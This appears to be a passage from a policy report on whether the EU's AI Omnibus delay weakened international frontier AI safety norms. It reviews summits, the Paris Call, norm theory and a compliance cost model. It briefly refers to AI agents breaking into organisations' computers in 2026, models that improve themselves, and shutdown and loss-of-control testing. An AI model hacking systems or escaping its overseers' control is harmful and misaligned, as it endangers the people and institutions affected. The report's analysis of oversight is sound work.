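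The three cases marked "possibly" are weak evidence of influence. They came after the Omnibus, so it may have contributed, but domestic politics could also explain them. The evidence would be stronger if a minister had cited the EU's delay when withdrawing a bill, or if a bill's dates had changed to match the EU's new ones. The Korean remark about international standards comes closest, but it did not commit the government to changing its timetable.

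The test also misses laws that nobody proposed. Officials who were considering an EU-style law may have dropped the idea after reading about the Omnibus, and no record of legislation would show it. Kenya's and Nigeria's bills suggest that the delay did not have this effect everywhere.

### Benefits without a law

A country can benefit from the EU's obligations on frontier AI developers without enacting them itself, because people there often use the same models as Europeans. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends largely on its training data and safety training, which the developer chooses before release. If EU law leads a developer to remove such material from the training data, people in countries such as Kenya and Peru benefit too.

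Switzerland appears to rely on the reach of EU law. The government rejected a law like the AI Act and chose to adjust existing laws to implement the Council of Europe's AI convention. Switzerland has no rules on how developers assess or test general-purpose models, and an expert who reviewed the Swiss findings attributed this to the reach of EU law. Swiss companies that sell AI in the EU must follow the Act, and Swiss customers may get the same models as customers in the EU.

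Countries with few experts could also pass information to the AI Office. Iradukunda has suggested that a government keep a database of serious AI incidents, organised by the types of harm in the EU's Code of Practice. Suppose a Kenyan hospital found that a chatbot had helped someone make a poison. Kenya has no power to evaluate the American model behind the chatbot, but the AI Office does, and it could order the developer to reduce the risk in Europe. The developer might then fix the model for everyone. Iradukunda also warned that the better-funded partner in this arrangement would decide which problems mattered most.

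European customers pass on other duties through contracts. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examined how this affects companies in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. For example, a bank in Frankfurt that buys credit scores from a company in Lagos might ask how the company tested its system and what data it used. The company might have to answer to keep the contract, even if Nigerian law did not require it to.

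Here the EU's delay probably does reduce the benefit. The Omnibus postponed the duties for credit scoring, a high-risk use, until December 2027, although Okoro and Radeljić still give the old date. Until then, the bank has less reason to demand evidence from its supplier in Lagos, though privacy law and financial regulation may still lead it to ask. Nigerian borrowers may lose the most if the same company also scores them with a system it would otherwise have tested more carefully.

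The frontier duties have not changed, so the delay does not directly reduce the benefits of safer models, but those benefits are still insecure. The AI Office receives developers' full risk reports, while regulators in Kenya or Switzerland have no right to see them. A developer could comply with a European order by adding a filter that works only for European accounts. If the Commission stopped enforcing the frontier duties, a country that had relied on them would have no law of its own to replace them.

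## Did the EU's turn weaken international agreement on frontier AI safety?

International agreements on AI became vaguer about frontier safety after the Seoul summit of May 2024. The United States, Britain and the countries that hosted the later summits caused most of the change, and the EU largely went along with it. On 16 September 2026, the president of the European Commission called for slower frontier development and more international cooperation. Nine days later, the United States announced AI talks with China that did not include the EU.

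### The forums compared

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted the next three. The Group of Seven (G7), the Council of Europe and a network of government testing institutes also worked on related commitments.

| Forum | What the participants agreed | The EU's part | Who held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process, October 2023 | Voluntary code for developers on testing, security and incident reporting | Helped write it and called it a complement to the AI Act | No G7 member |
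| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Signed; asked for common testing standards, incident reporting and an alert system | Neither the United States nor China; both signed |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to set risk limits and publish safety frameworks | Signed the leaders' declaration | China did not sign the governments' statements |
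| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Signed; had wanted it to cover private companies fully | The United States resisted full coverage, then signed |
| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Joint research and testing exercises | AI Office joined | China is not a member |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI | Signed; announced investment | The United States and Britain |
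| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Voluntary declaration, mostly on spreading AI's benefits | Endorsed | The United States endorsed it but rejected global governance |

The Seoul promises were the most specific. Companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral promised to say in advance which risks they would treat as intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contained a comparable promise.

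The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty in the table, but it does little about frontier models. It contains no duty to test for dangerous capabilities and excludes national security. The Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted private companies fully covered, while the United States wanted the treaty to bind only public bodies. Negotiators compromised by letting each country either apply the convention's rules directly to companies or deal with them through other measures. They settled on this in the spring of 2024, as the EU was adopting the AI Act and several months before the Draghi report on competitiveness. The EU therefore failed to get a strict treaty even when its own commitment to regulation was strongest.

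### Paris, February 2025

France's AI Action Summit had a wider programme than Britain's summit. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists trusted AI, "following on from the Bletchley Park and Seoul Summits", as one of four priorities. The others are sharing AI's benefits, independent access to AI resources, and an international framework for governing AI.

The final statement was correspondingly broad. Signatories called for a "global dialogue" on governing AI and wanted to prevent a few companies from dominating the market, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries, including China and India, signed the statement, as did the EU.

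The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, as TRT World's *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation* reports. The British prime minister's spokesperson said only that Britain signed what it considered in its national interest, but the British government also complained that the statement was too vague about governance and said too little about national security. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", partly because it had done too little to prepare for threats from AI.

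The EU concentrated on investment. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, a day after President Emmanuel Macron publicised €109 billion for projects in France. She defended the AI Act in the same speech but promised to cut red tape. EU leaders also met Macron in Paris to discuss AI and competitiveness. Slovak President Peter Pellegrini said they agreed to support innovation and build large data centres. They also discussed common rules against misuse and disinformation, according to Pravda's *Musíme naskočiť na vlak umelej inteligencie, uviedol Pellegrini na stretnutí európskych lídrov*.

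### New Delhi and the renamed institutes

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, made development and access to AI the main subjects of its own summit in New Delhi. The United States and Britain both endorsed the declaration this time, probably because it required so little of them. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

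The network of AI safety institutes dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its two most prominent members had already dropped the word. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The EU's member, the AI Office, never had "safety" in its name, and nothing in this sequence suggests that the EU prompted the change.

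The work also changed less than the new names suggest. The British institute still tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. But governments that had been willing to put "safety" in an institute's name in 2023 no longer wanted it there two years later, which is a small sign that the norm had lost political support.

### Did Europe's competitiveness agenda move the summits?

The timing is the best evidence that the EU's turn weakened international agreement on frontier AI safety. The Commission had announced in January 2025 that it would cut red tape (ECFR, *Regulate or stagnate*, 2025). On the last day of the Paris summit, it adopted the work programme that withdrew the AI Liability Directive. An EU member state hosted the summit, and European leaders used it to advertise investment. In May, Raluca Csernatoni of the think tank Carnegie Europe concluded that deregulation put the EU's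 "norm-setting credibility" at risk (*The EU's AI Power Play*, 2025).

But France planned the summit's programme during 2024, before the Commission changed course. Macron wanted the summit to win investment for France, and would have wanted that whatever Brussels did with the AI Act. He also answered Vance by calling global rules part of the foundation that would allow AI to endure. India, the host in New Delhi, had its own reasons to emphasise development, since it has few frontier developers to regulate and a large population that could gain from cheap AI services.

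It is even harder to blame Europe for the American refusal. The Biden administration had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, but the Trump administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit. A stricter European position would have given Vance more to object to. If the EU had insisted on turning the Seoul promises into firm risk limits, the United States would almost certainly have refused that too.

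The EU could still have sought a stronger text from the governments that were willing to sign. Nearly 60 countries signed the Paris statement without the United States, so winning American consent was no longer a reason to keep it vague. Some signatories, such as China and India, might have left if the statement had required outside testing of models, but a smaller group might have accepted that requirement. Europe's competitiveness agenda therefore probably affected what the signatories asked of one another more than it affected who signed.

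### Von der Leyen's call to slow down

After the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, the Commission gave frontier safety much more attention. In her State of the Union address on 16 September, von der Leyen warned that new models would soon allow hacking on an unprecedented scale. She was also worried about models that help build more capable versions of themselves. She said the heads of the most advanced companies had told the EU that it was time to slow work on such models. She added that governments should be at least as clear about the danger as the companies were.

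Her proposals were modest compared with the warning. She would invite the leading developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down, but Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) notes that she gave no date. She also promised joint work with Canada, Britain and others on testing models, verifying claims about them, early warning and security. This list is close to what she asked for at Bletchley almost three years earlier. She proposed no legal limit on how fast companies could develop models and no new duty under the AI Act.

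Soares and Jahangir (2026) also note in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* that von der Leyen called European AI essential to the continent's independence in 2025, but now says Europe could gain the most from frontier technology without developing it. That makes a slowdown easier for the EU to support, because most of the companies that would have to slow down are American or Chinese. It also gives the American and Chinese governments a reason to suspect the EU's motives.

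The EU was still pursuing its competitiveness agenda. In the same *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) told Parliament that the Commission's 12 omnibus proposals were saving businesses and others around €17 billion a year in administrative costs.

### The call for an international body

Five days later, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when models crossed certain capability thresholds.

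Von der Leyen signed, along with leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries. The signatories asked for oversight but not for a slowdown, so signing won her no public support for the most ambitious part of her speech.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison explains the institution's purpose better than how it would work. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and put seals on equipment, but a frontier model is a file that a company can copy, so an AI inspector would probably need access to the company's computing records and to the model itself.

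The appeal's signatories named no capability thresholds and created no agency, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal, but the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

Europe was divided too. Only eight of the EU's 27 member states signed at the launch, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. Italy and Poland, like France, did not. After the Paris summit, ECFR had advised the EU to work with Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea. None of the five signed at the launch, although Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa did.

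Stubb hoped to bring in the United States and China later. He preferred a body within the UN but told Politico that the options should stay open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Støre thought the G7 and the G20 might make faster progress.

The Trump administration did not soften its opposition to international regulation. On 29 September, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, acknowledged that it had publicly rejected such regulation because it feared harm to innovation. She said the EU would still seek an agreement on safety and security and would continue to enforce its own rules (mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին. Մենք կշարունակենք պնդել գլոբալ արհեստական ինտելեկտի անվտանգության կանոնների վրա* (2026)).

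### The US–China dialogue

The United States was willing to talk to China, however. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the latter simply an AI dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

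The US and Chinese governments have jurisdiction over nearly all the leading frontier developers. If an American model attacked a Chinese power grid, US officials could use the incident channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The EU could not have replaced either government there, however strict its laws were. Its absence is therefore poor evidence that postponing the high-risk rules reduced its influence.

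The dialogue between Washington and Beijing may still affect Europeans, because the two governments could agree on which incidents to report to each other and leave out harms that Europeans care about, such as breaches of fundamental rights. They could also agree on nothing beyond the communication channel itself. They had announced no common testing standard or limit on development, so the dialogue had not yet produced an alternative to European rules.

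### Macron's meeting with the developers

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 participants in Paris and online. They included the leaders of Canada, Japan, Britain, Norway and Finland, the American treasury secretary, and executives from seven companies, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei. The meeting ended with the signing of a Paris Call for AI safety (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*, 2026).

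Developers promised to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and build ways to shut the models down. The evaluations would cover cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a common database. Governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

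The French presidency described the Paris Call as the first declaration to combine companies' commitments with an international response on the most advanced models. But companies had already made international promises in Seoul, and those went further in one respect by requiring a company to stop if it could not keep a model within its limits. The Paris Call goes further on sharing test results. Macron's office gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

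The treasury secretary's presence shows that the Trump administration was willing at least to attend an international meeting on frontier risks, though ABC Color does not report that the United States signed. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could supervise models differently. Britain's Andy Burnham offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. These were responses to Macron, who had brought the main American developers together within eight weeks of von der Leyen's promise to invite them.

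### The Dublin meeting

EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November for what officials called their first in-depth discussion of AI. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, had invited Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, to speak about competitiveness and "AI sovereignty". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, was due to speak next about safety and AI's effects on society (Interfax-Ukraine's *Голова Євроради запросив європейських лідерів на неформальний саміт ЄС з питань ШІ*).

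Von der Leyen told reporters afterwards that Hinton had urged Europe to initiate global governance of AI. She compared the controls that leaders had discussed to those in the pharmaceutical industry, where companies test products intensively before release. If she meant that a regulator should approve AI products before release, that would go beyond the AI Act. She also said that the EU now received "a lot of praise" for being first to regulate AI, according to LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*.

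Mistral had not joined the American executives' calls for a slowdown, which it regarded as a tactic to protect their lead, and it wanted Europe to speed up (Boursorama's *A Dublin, les dirigeants de l'UE débattent pour la première fois*). The suspicion is reasonable, since a pause would suit whichever company was ahead when it began. But it does not show that the dangers are invented, and Mistral has its own commercial interest in catching up. Nor did Mistral object to every safety commitment, since Mensch had taken part in Macron's meeting four days earlier and the company signed the Paris Call.

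The leaders were not expected to take any major decision, and the most concrete plans afterwards were about funding. Von der Leyen said that the EU needed at least €500 billion of investment for "tech sovereignty" and promised a proposal on financing, The Brussels Times reports. On safety, Costa argued that the EU's experience with the AI Act allowed it to help shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). The leaders will discuss the subject again on 5 February 2027.

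### A global agreement after the midterms?

The Financial Times' *EU renews push for global AI rules after midterms weaken Trump* (16 November 2026) reported that Brussels thought an international deal had become easier to reach. According to Uuk's summary, von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss global governance with the new Congress but expected it to take time. The EU had not published a draft agreement, so it is unclear whether it wants a treaty with inspections or another set of voluntary promises.

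The midterm election changes less than Brussels seems to hope. American presidents negotiate treaties, and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them. Democrats will not have that many seats, and they cannot make Trump open negotiations. They also could not pass a domestic law closer to the EU's on their own, and Trump has threatened to veto one (Bertoldi and Buti, 2026, *How the Midterms Could Deflate the AI Bubble*). ECFR's *Friendlier Congress, restless president* recommends courting Democrats on technology but notes that Europe did not feature in the campaign.

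Canada has been the most responsive partner. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, attended von der Leyen's September speech at her invitation, signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal and joined Macron's meeting. Canada has also proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Uuk reports that three civil society groups asked EU leaders in November to support the board, which suggests the EU had not yet done so.

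### What standing did the EU have left?

The EU has retreated from its rules on hiring software, but its law and Code still cover pre-release testing, independent evaluation and incident reporting for systemic-risk models. It can therefore ask other governments for all three without hypocrisy.

The EU is in a weaker position on liability. It had dropped its proposed AI liability law 21 months before governments at Macron's meeting promised to clarify who pays for large-scale harm. European officials who raise liability abroad will have to explain why the EU could not agree on a much narrower law.

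The Commission's chief scientific advisers and ethics group think its standing could still suffer. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published three days after the Dublin meeting, they recommended against compromising existing legislation. They also wanted the EU to stay vigilant "in the face of external pressures" and to become able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that build them.

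The AI Act also lets the EU require developers to provide information that Britain's institute can only request. Most of it is confidential, so officials would need safeguards or the companies' consent before sharing it with partners. If they shared even anonymised incident reports through the G7 or the institute network, countries such as Canada and Japan would have a practical reason to work with the EU while the United States refused to negotiate.

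## Did the EU recalibrate its rules or erode a norm?

Defenders and critics of the AI Omnibus mostly agree about which duties it changed, but they disagree about what companies and other governments learned from it. Defenders say the EU fixed an unworkable timetable. Critics say the EU showed that enough pressure can make it reopen any of its rules, including the duties on frontier models, which it has so far left unchanged.

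### The case for recalibration

In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for high-risk AI. The standards were not ready by November 2025, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as the Commission's reason for seeking more time. Starting the high-risk duties on time anyway could have led to widespread, open breaches from the first day, which may have damaged respect for the law more than a late start.

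*The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys, says the proposal changed timing and procedure but left the Act's risk categories and substantive duties alone. The final Omnibus went somewhat further, for example by weakening the duty on AI literacy. The description still holds for frontier developers, because their safety duties did not change and the AI Office gained powers over applications built on their models. The new dates are also fixed, so delaying the standards would not by itself give anyone more time.

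But late standards only partly excuse the delay. Caroli pointed out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the Act does not legally need the standards, because companies can show compliance in other ways. Member states were also slow to set up the national authorities that the Act requires. Only three of the 27 had designated both required authorities by early 2025, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). This strengthens the practical case for a delay, but it also means governments voted to postpone a law partly because they had not prepared for it.

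### The case for erosion

The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) argues in *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation* that the EU gave in to the United States and American technology companies. It objects that the EU revised the AI Act before its key provisions applied, and without a full impact assessment. Legislators therefore had not yet seen what the high-risk duties would cost or prevent. PISM concludes that European rules lose much of their influence abroad when the EU compromises its own laws.

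This argument can extend to frontier models. A developer that once had to treat the AI Act's dates as settled has now seen the EU move some of them after a year of complaints from industry. The next time a duty looks expensive, lobbying for a delay may seem more worthwhile than preparing early. The fixed dates offer limited reassurance because August 2026 was also a fixed date before the EU moved it.

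The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America* calls the package a "capitulation" and argues that the EU will gain little from it. The article draws on a 2024 paper by Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, barriers to foreign talent and the lack of a true digital single market. Europe had hardly any technology regulation before 2010, yet it produced no rival to Google or Amazon in those years. If Bradford is right, the EU damaged its credibility without addressing the main causes of its technology gap.

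Both critics concede part of the defence. PISM acknowledges that the standards were late, and The Next Web calls a longer deadline defensible if they were. The evidence of American pressure is also weaker than the word "capitulation" implies. Poland and Denmark favoured deregulation for their own reasons, according to PISM, and German manufacturers and their chancellor pushed hardest in the final talks. CEPA describes a "Washington Pull" towards lighter rules, but alongside Europe's own wish for more innovation. It also notes that the Commission opened three investigations into cloud services under the Digital Markets Act the day before it published the Omnibus. That timing makes it unlikely that the Commission's only aim was to please Washington.

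The most dramatic criticism came shortly before the proposal was published, when 127 civil society groups warned of the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history. Their letter covered the whole digital package, including changes to privacy law, so it is poor evidence about safety duties for frontier models.

### Raposo's objection to both

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Omnibus changes were "more cosmetic than real". In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act's main faults lie in its design, which the Omnibus barely touched. The standards are meant to work across fields as different as healthcare and policing, so one that suits a hospital may be almost useless to a police force. Products that already need safety checks under other EU laws depend on testing bodies qualified under both regimes, and there are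 few of them. The Omnibus lets one body do both checks, but this helps only if enough bodies are able to do both.

Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision, have a similar problem. The Omnibus gave member states until August 2027 to open one and created another at EU level. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith is exempt from administrative fines but can still be liable for harm. Raposo doubts that many companies will volunteer for such scrutiny in return for little more than guidance.

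She sees the delay as neither a victory for industry nor a betrayal of fundamental rights. Complex and uncertain rules favour companies that can afford lawyers, and a later deadline leaves everyone else uncertain for longer. She welcomes the ban on systems that make sexual images without consent, because legislators identified a particular harm and addressed it. The Good Lobby also praises the ban, and says the test is whether Brussels uses the extra time to make the Act work better.

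Raposo's account fits high-risk applications better than frontier models. She criticises the 10^25-operation threshold because only a few frontier developers can confidently tell whether a model crosses it. But the duty to notify falls on those developers, who know how much computing power they used. The threshold is a bigger problem for the AI Office, which has to check their reports.

### How norms spread

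Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe three stages by which international norms take hold. First, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt a norm. If enough do, it spreads quickly in what they call a cascade, as other governments come under pressure to conform and want their peers' approval. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

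Votes for women followed this pattern. The first American women's rights convention met in 1848, but it took until 1930 for 20 countries to grant women the vote, all under strong pressure from campaigners at home. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years, some without that pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have adopted a norm, though they admit that nobody has a good theory of why.

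By this measure, a legal duty to evaluate frontier models never came close to a cascade. Of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU clearly has one, and South Korea possibly does. The worldwide share is probably lower, since the sample was chosen from places that matter in AI policy. Because most governments had never adopted the duty, the Omnibus could have slowed its spread but could not have undone an established norm. The expectation that developers publish safety frameworks has spread much further, but mainly among companies and American states.

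Some countries also matter more than others. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state, or if others respect its moral standing. The campaign against land mines produced a widely accepted treaty in 1997 although the United States refused to join. Frontier safety is harder to achieve that way, because a country can give up its own mines whatever the United States does, but it cannot make an American laboratory test its models by setting an example. The EU's market gives it some power over those laboratories, so its willingness to enforce the Act matters more than the number of countries that copy the Act.

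### Disputes that weaken a norm

People argue about strong norms as well as weakening ones. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) distinguishes disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid. Two governments that disagree about whether an interrogation method counts as torture are arguing about how the ban on torture applies, while a government that says torture is acceptable is disputing the ban's validity.

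Arguments about how to apply a norm often help it by making its meaning clearer. Even a breach can strengthen the norm if the offender pleads an exception or other governments condemn what it did. The norm is in more danger when people question the norm itself and never settle the argument. Breaches then become common, and others stop calling them breaches. *International Norm Disputes* (2023), a later book by Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and others, compared six cases, including commercial whaling, torture and the slave trade, and found that norms are likely to weaken when challengers dispute their core claims but remain robust when the dispute is about application.

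The table sorts the main claims about the EU's rules in this way.

| Claim | Who makes it | What it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and national authorities are not ready | EU legislators | Application: when companies can reasonably comply |
| The high-risk rules should wait until their drawbacks are clearer | Draghi | Both: it asks for time but leaves open whether the duties are worth keeping |
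| Europe needs lighter rules to compete | Commission, business groups | Either, depending on whether they want cheaper compliance or less protection |
| The Act does not cover models still in testing | Some lawyers and members of the European Parliament | Application: when the duties begin |
| Too much regulation could kill the industry | US Vice President Vance | Mostly validity: whether governments should impose such duties |
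| The Act's standards and procedures are badly designed | Raposo | Mostly application: how to make the rules workable |
| The delay lets risky systems escape the Act | Lagodinsky, Corporate Europe Observatory | Neither: it defends the duties and objects to the exemption |
| The EU gave in to outside pressure | PISM | Neither: it accuses the EU of failing to uphold its own rules |

The legislators' stated reasons for the delay are therefore mostly about application, which favours recalibration. Arguments about competitiveness are harder to classify. A company that wants to write one safety report instead of three may fully accept the duty to report, while a company that wants to write none because its rivals write none has rejected it. The Omnibus contains both kinds of change, since it simplified paperwork but also lowered the standard employers must meet in training their staff. None of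 its changes concerned whether frontier developers should test their models.

Governments can also give a technical reason to hide a political one, but the fact that they give a reason can still be evidence of a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that when the United States explained why it still needed land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them. Without that norm, it would not have needed to explain itself. The EU likewise felt obliged to justify the delay, and its critics thought the justification worth attacking.

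The excuse will become less convincing if the EU keeps using it. Businesses are already asking for more. Seventeen companies, consultancies and trade bodies spoke to Politico about the EU's simplification drive, which extends beyond AI, and a common complaint was that the EU is poorly suited to undoing its own laws (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). If each concession leads to another demand, companies may never treat the AI Act as settled, which is one of the conditions that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann associate with erosion.

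### How an unchanged duty can weaken

A duty can lose force without any change to its wording if companies stop expecting anyone to enforce it. In a simple model, a developer complies when

C < p × F

C is the cost of complying, p is the developer's estimate of the chance that the Commission will fine it for a breach, and F is the fine it expects.

In a hypothetical case, thorough outside testing would cost a developer an extra €60 million, and the developer expects a €400 million fine for skipping the tests.

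| Perceived chance of a fine | Expected penalty | Cost of complying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | €120 million | €60 million | Test |
| 5% | €20 million | €60 million | Skip the tests |

The law and the fine are the same in both rows. The developer skips the tests once it puts the chance of a fine below 15%, the point at which the expected penalty equals the cost of the tests. Raising the fine would not help much. At a 5% chance, even the maximum fine of €1.2 billion for a developer with a turnover of €40 billion would mean an expected penalty of €60 million, just enough to match that cost.

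Developers would keep complying with cheap duties longer than with expensive ones. If a written risk report cost €5 million and the fine for omitting it were the same €400 million, the developer would still write the report at a 5% chance of enforcement. Regulators might then receive every document on time while the testing behind those documents got worse.

The model leaves out damage to the developer's reputation. If news of the breach also cost the developer €1 billion in business, and there was a 5% chance of both the fine and the bad publicity, the expected loss would rise to €70 million and the developer would pay for the tests after all. Journalists and whistleblowers can also expose a breach that the Commission never punishes.

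It also leaves out the Commission's power to take a model off the market. A 2% chance of losing €3 billion in European sales would add €60 million to the expected cost of a breach, three times the expected fine in the second row. But the Commission might hesitate to use such a severe power if European companies depended on the model.

Developers have reasons to test their models that do not depend on the EU. A developer whose model attacks other companies' computers can face lawsuits and lose customers, and many people who build these models want them to be safe. American state laws may require some of the same work. If developers expect less enforcement from the EU, the change would therefore matter most for practices that are expensive, hard for outsiders to see and required only in Europe.

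Nobody appears to have published how likely frontier developers think they are to be fined. The Omnibus may have lowered their estimates by showing how much the EU worries about competitiveness, and the AI Office's letters after the summer break-ins may have raised them again.

### Leicht's case that enforcement is fragile

In his January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that the chance of burdensome enforcement was always low. He accepts that the Act's weaknesses apply least to its duties on general-purpose models, and he calls the Code's safety chapter "a very effective implementation tool". But he expects that whenever a duty becomes too annoying, a frontier developer will call on the American government and use its own economic weight to escape it.

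Leicht also thinks the conditions that let the EU regulate companies abroad are gone. In his view, such laws work best when officials negotiate them quietly and companies build compliance into their routines before politicians take much notice. He suggests that the GDPR benefited from this. Great powers now compete over AI, and Washington watches every foreign rule that binds American technology companies. He expects that even a Democratic administration would not welcome European control over these companies.

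He adds that trying anyway can do harm. US opponents of safety rules can dismiss them as European imports, and safety advocates make this easier when they openly describe EU law as a way to constrain American laboratories. He would rather middle powers prepare for AI's effects, for example by strengthening their defences against criminals who misuse it.

Schwab and colleagues reply that middle powers have already made this change. Most of the rules they mapped concern how people use AI, in areas such as government purchasing, online platforms and banking. Prohibitions target what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. They regard this as a different approach to regulation, not a failed attempt to control developers. They also think middle powers could build the practical systems that support international agreements, even if no single one could write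 a treaty that binds the laboratories.

This reply corrects Leicht's account of what middle powers do, but it does not answer his point about enforcement. If nearly all middle powers regulate uses of AI rather than models, the EU is the main regulator of frontier developers outside the United States and China. A study of legal texts cannot show whether the Commission would enforce its rules against an American company that refused to comply.

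Events since January only partly support Leicht's view. Washington threatened trade measures the day after the Commission fined Google under another digital law, as he would expect, but the Commission had still imposed the fine. Public attention also added to the pressure for regulation after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. European leaders faced demands to use the Act, and several American developers asked for rules of their own. Leicht's prediction concerns enforcement that becomes costly for a developer, which the Commission has not yet tried against a frontier model.

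He also doubts that the EU's reporting channels add much to California's SB 53. They seem to add more than he thinks, since SB 53 would not have covered most of the summer's incidents.

### Other reasons norms might weaken

Even if safety norms have weakened since 2025, the EU may not be the cause. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion* (Lesch and Zimmermann, 2025) reviews competing explanations for why norms weaken, including the use of power, bad precedents and crises. For frontier AI, the main alternative explanations are competition between developers, American federal policy and the speed of technical progress.

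Competition gives each developer a reason to cut safety work that delays a release, whatever EU law requires. If one laboratory spends three months on outside testing while its rival spends one, the slower laboratory loses customers. It may conclude that its caution achieved nothing because people used the rival's model. Anthropic cited competitors as part of its reason for dropping its promise to pause. The same pressure can also lead companies to support a rule that binds both them and their rivals.

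American federal policy is harder to separate from the EU's. The administration's resistance to binding rules could weaken safety norms directly, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* says American lobbying for deregulation also influenced how the EU set its priorities for the Act. If Washington helped cause both the European delay and weaker norms elsewhere, the two would occur together even if the delay had no effect abroad.

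Rapid technical progress can weaken a norm without anybody rejecting it. A developer may keep its promise to test every model, but with tests that have become too easy to reveal what the newest models can do. Leicht calls the AI Act a snapshot of the assumptions of 2023. Schwab and colleagues observe that governments wrote many of their AI rules for models several steps behind today's. The Code partly guards against this by requiring developers to use state-of-the-art methods. Progress can also revive interest in safety, as happened when the break-ins made a theoretical danger visible.

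Each of these causes should change developers' behavior differently. If competition is responsible, developers should drop whatever slows them down most, including promises they made before the EU had any rules. If American policy is responsible, changes should follow decisions in Washington and affect American companies more than Chinese ones. If technical progress is responsible, companies should keep running the tests they promised, but the tests should reveal less. The EU's change of course would be the best explanation if, after November 2025, companies that sell heavily in Europe cut practices that only European law requires.

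### What each position predicts

| What to watch | Recalibration | Erosion | Raposo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties in December 2027 | They begin on time, with usable standards | The EU postpones or weakens them again | They may begin, but companies are still unsure how to comply |
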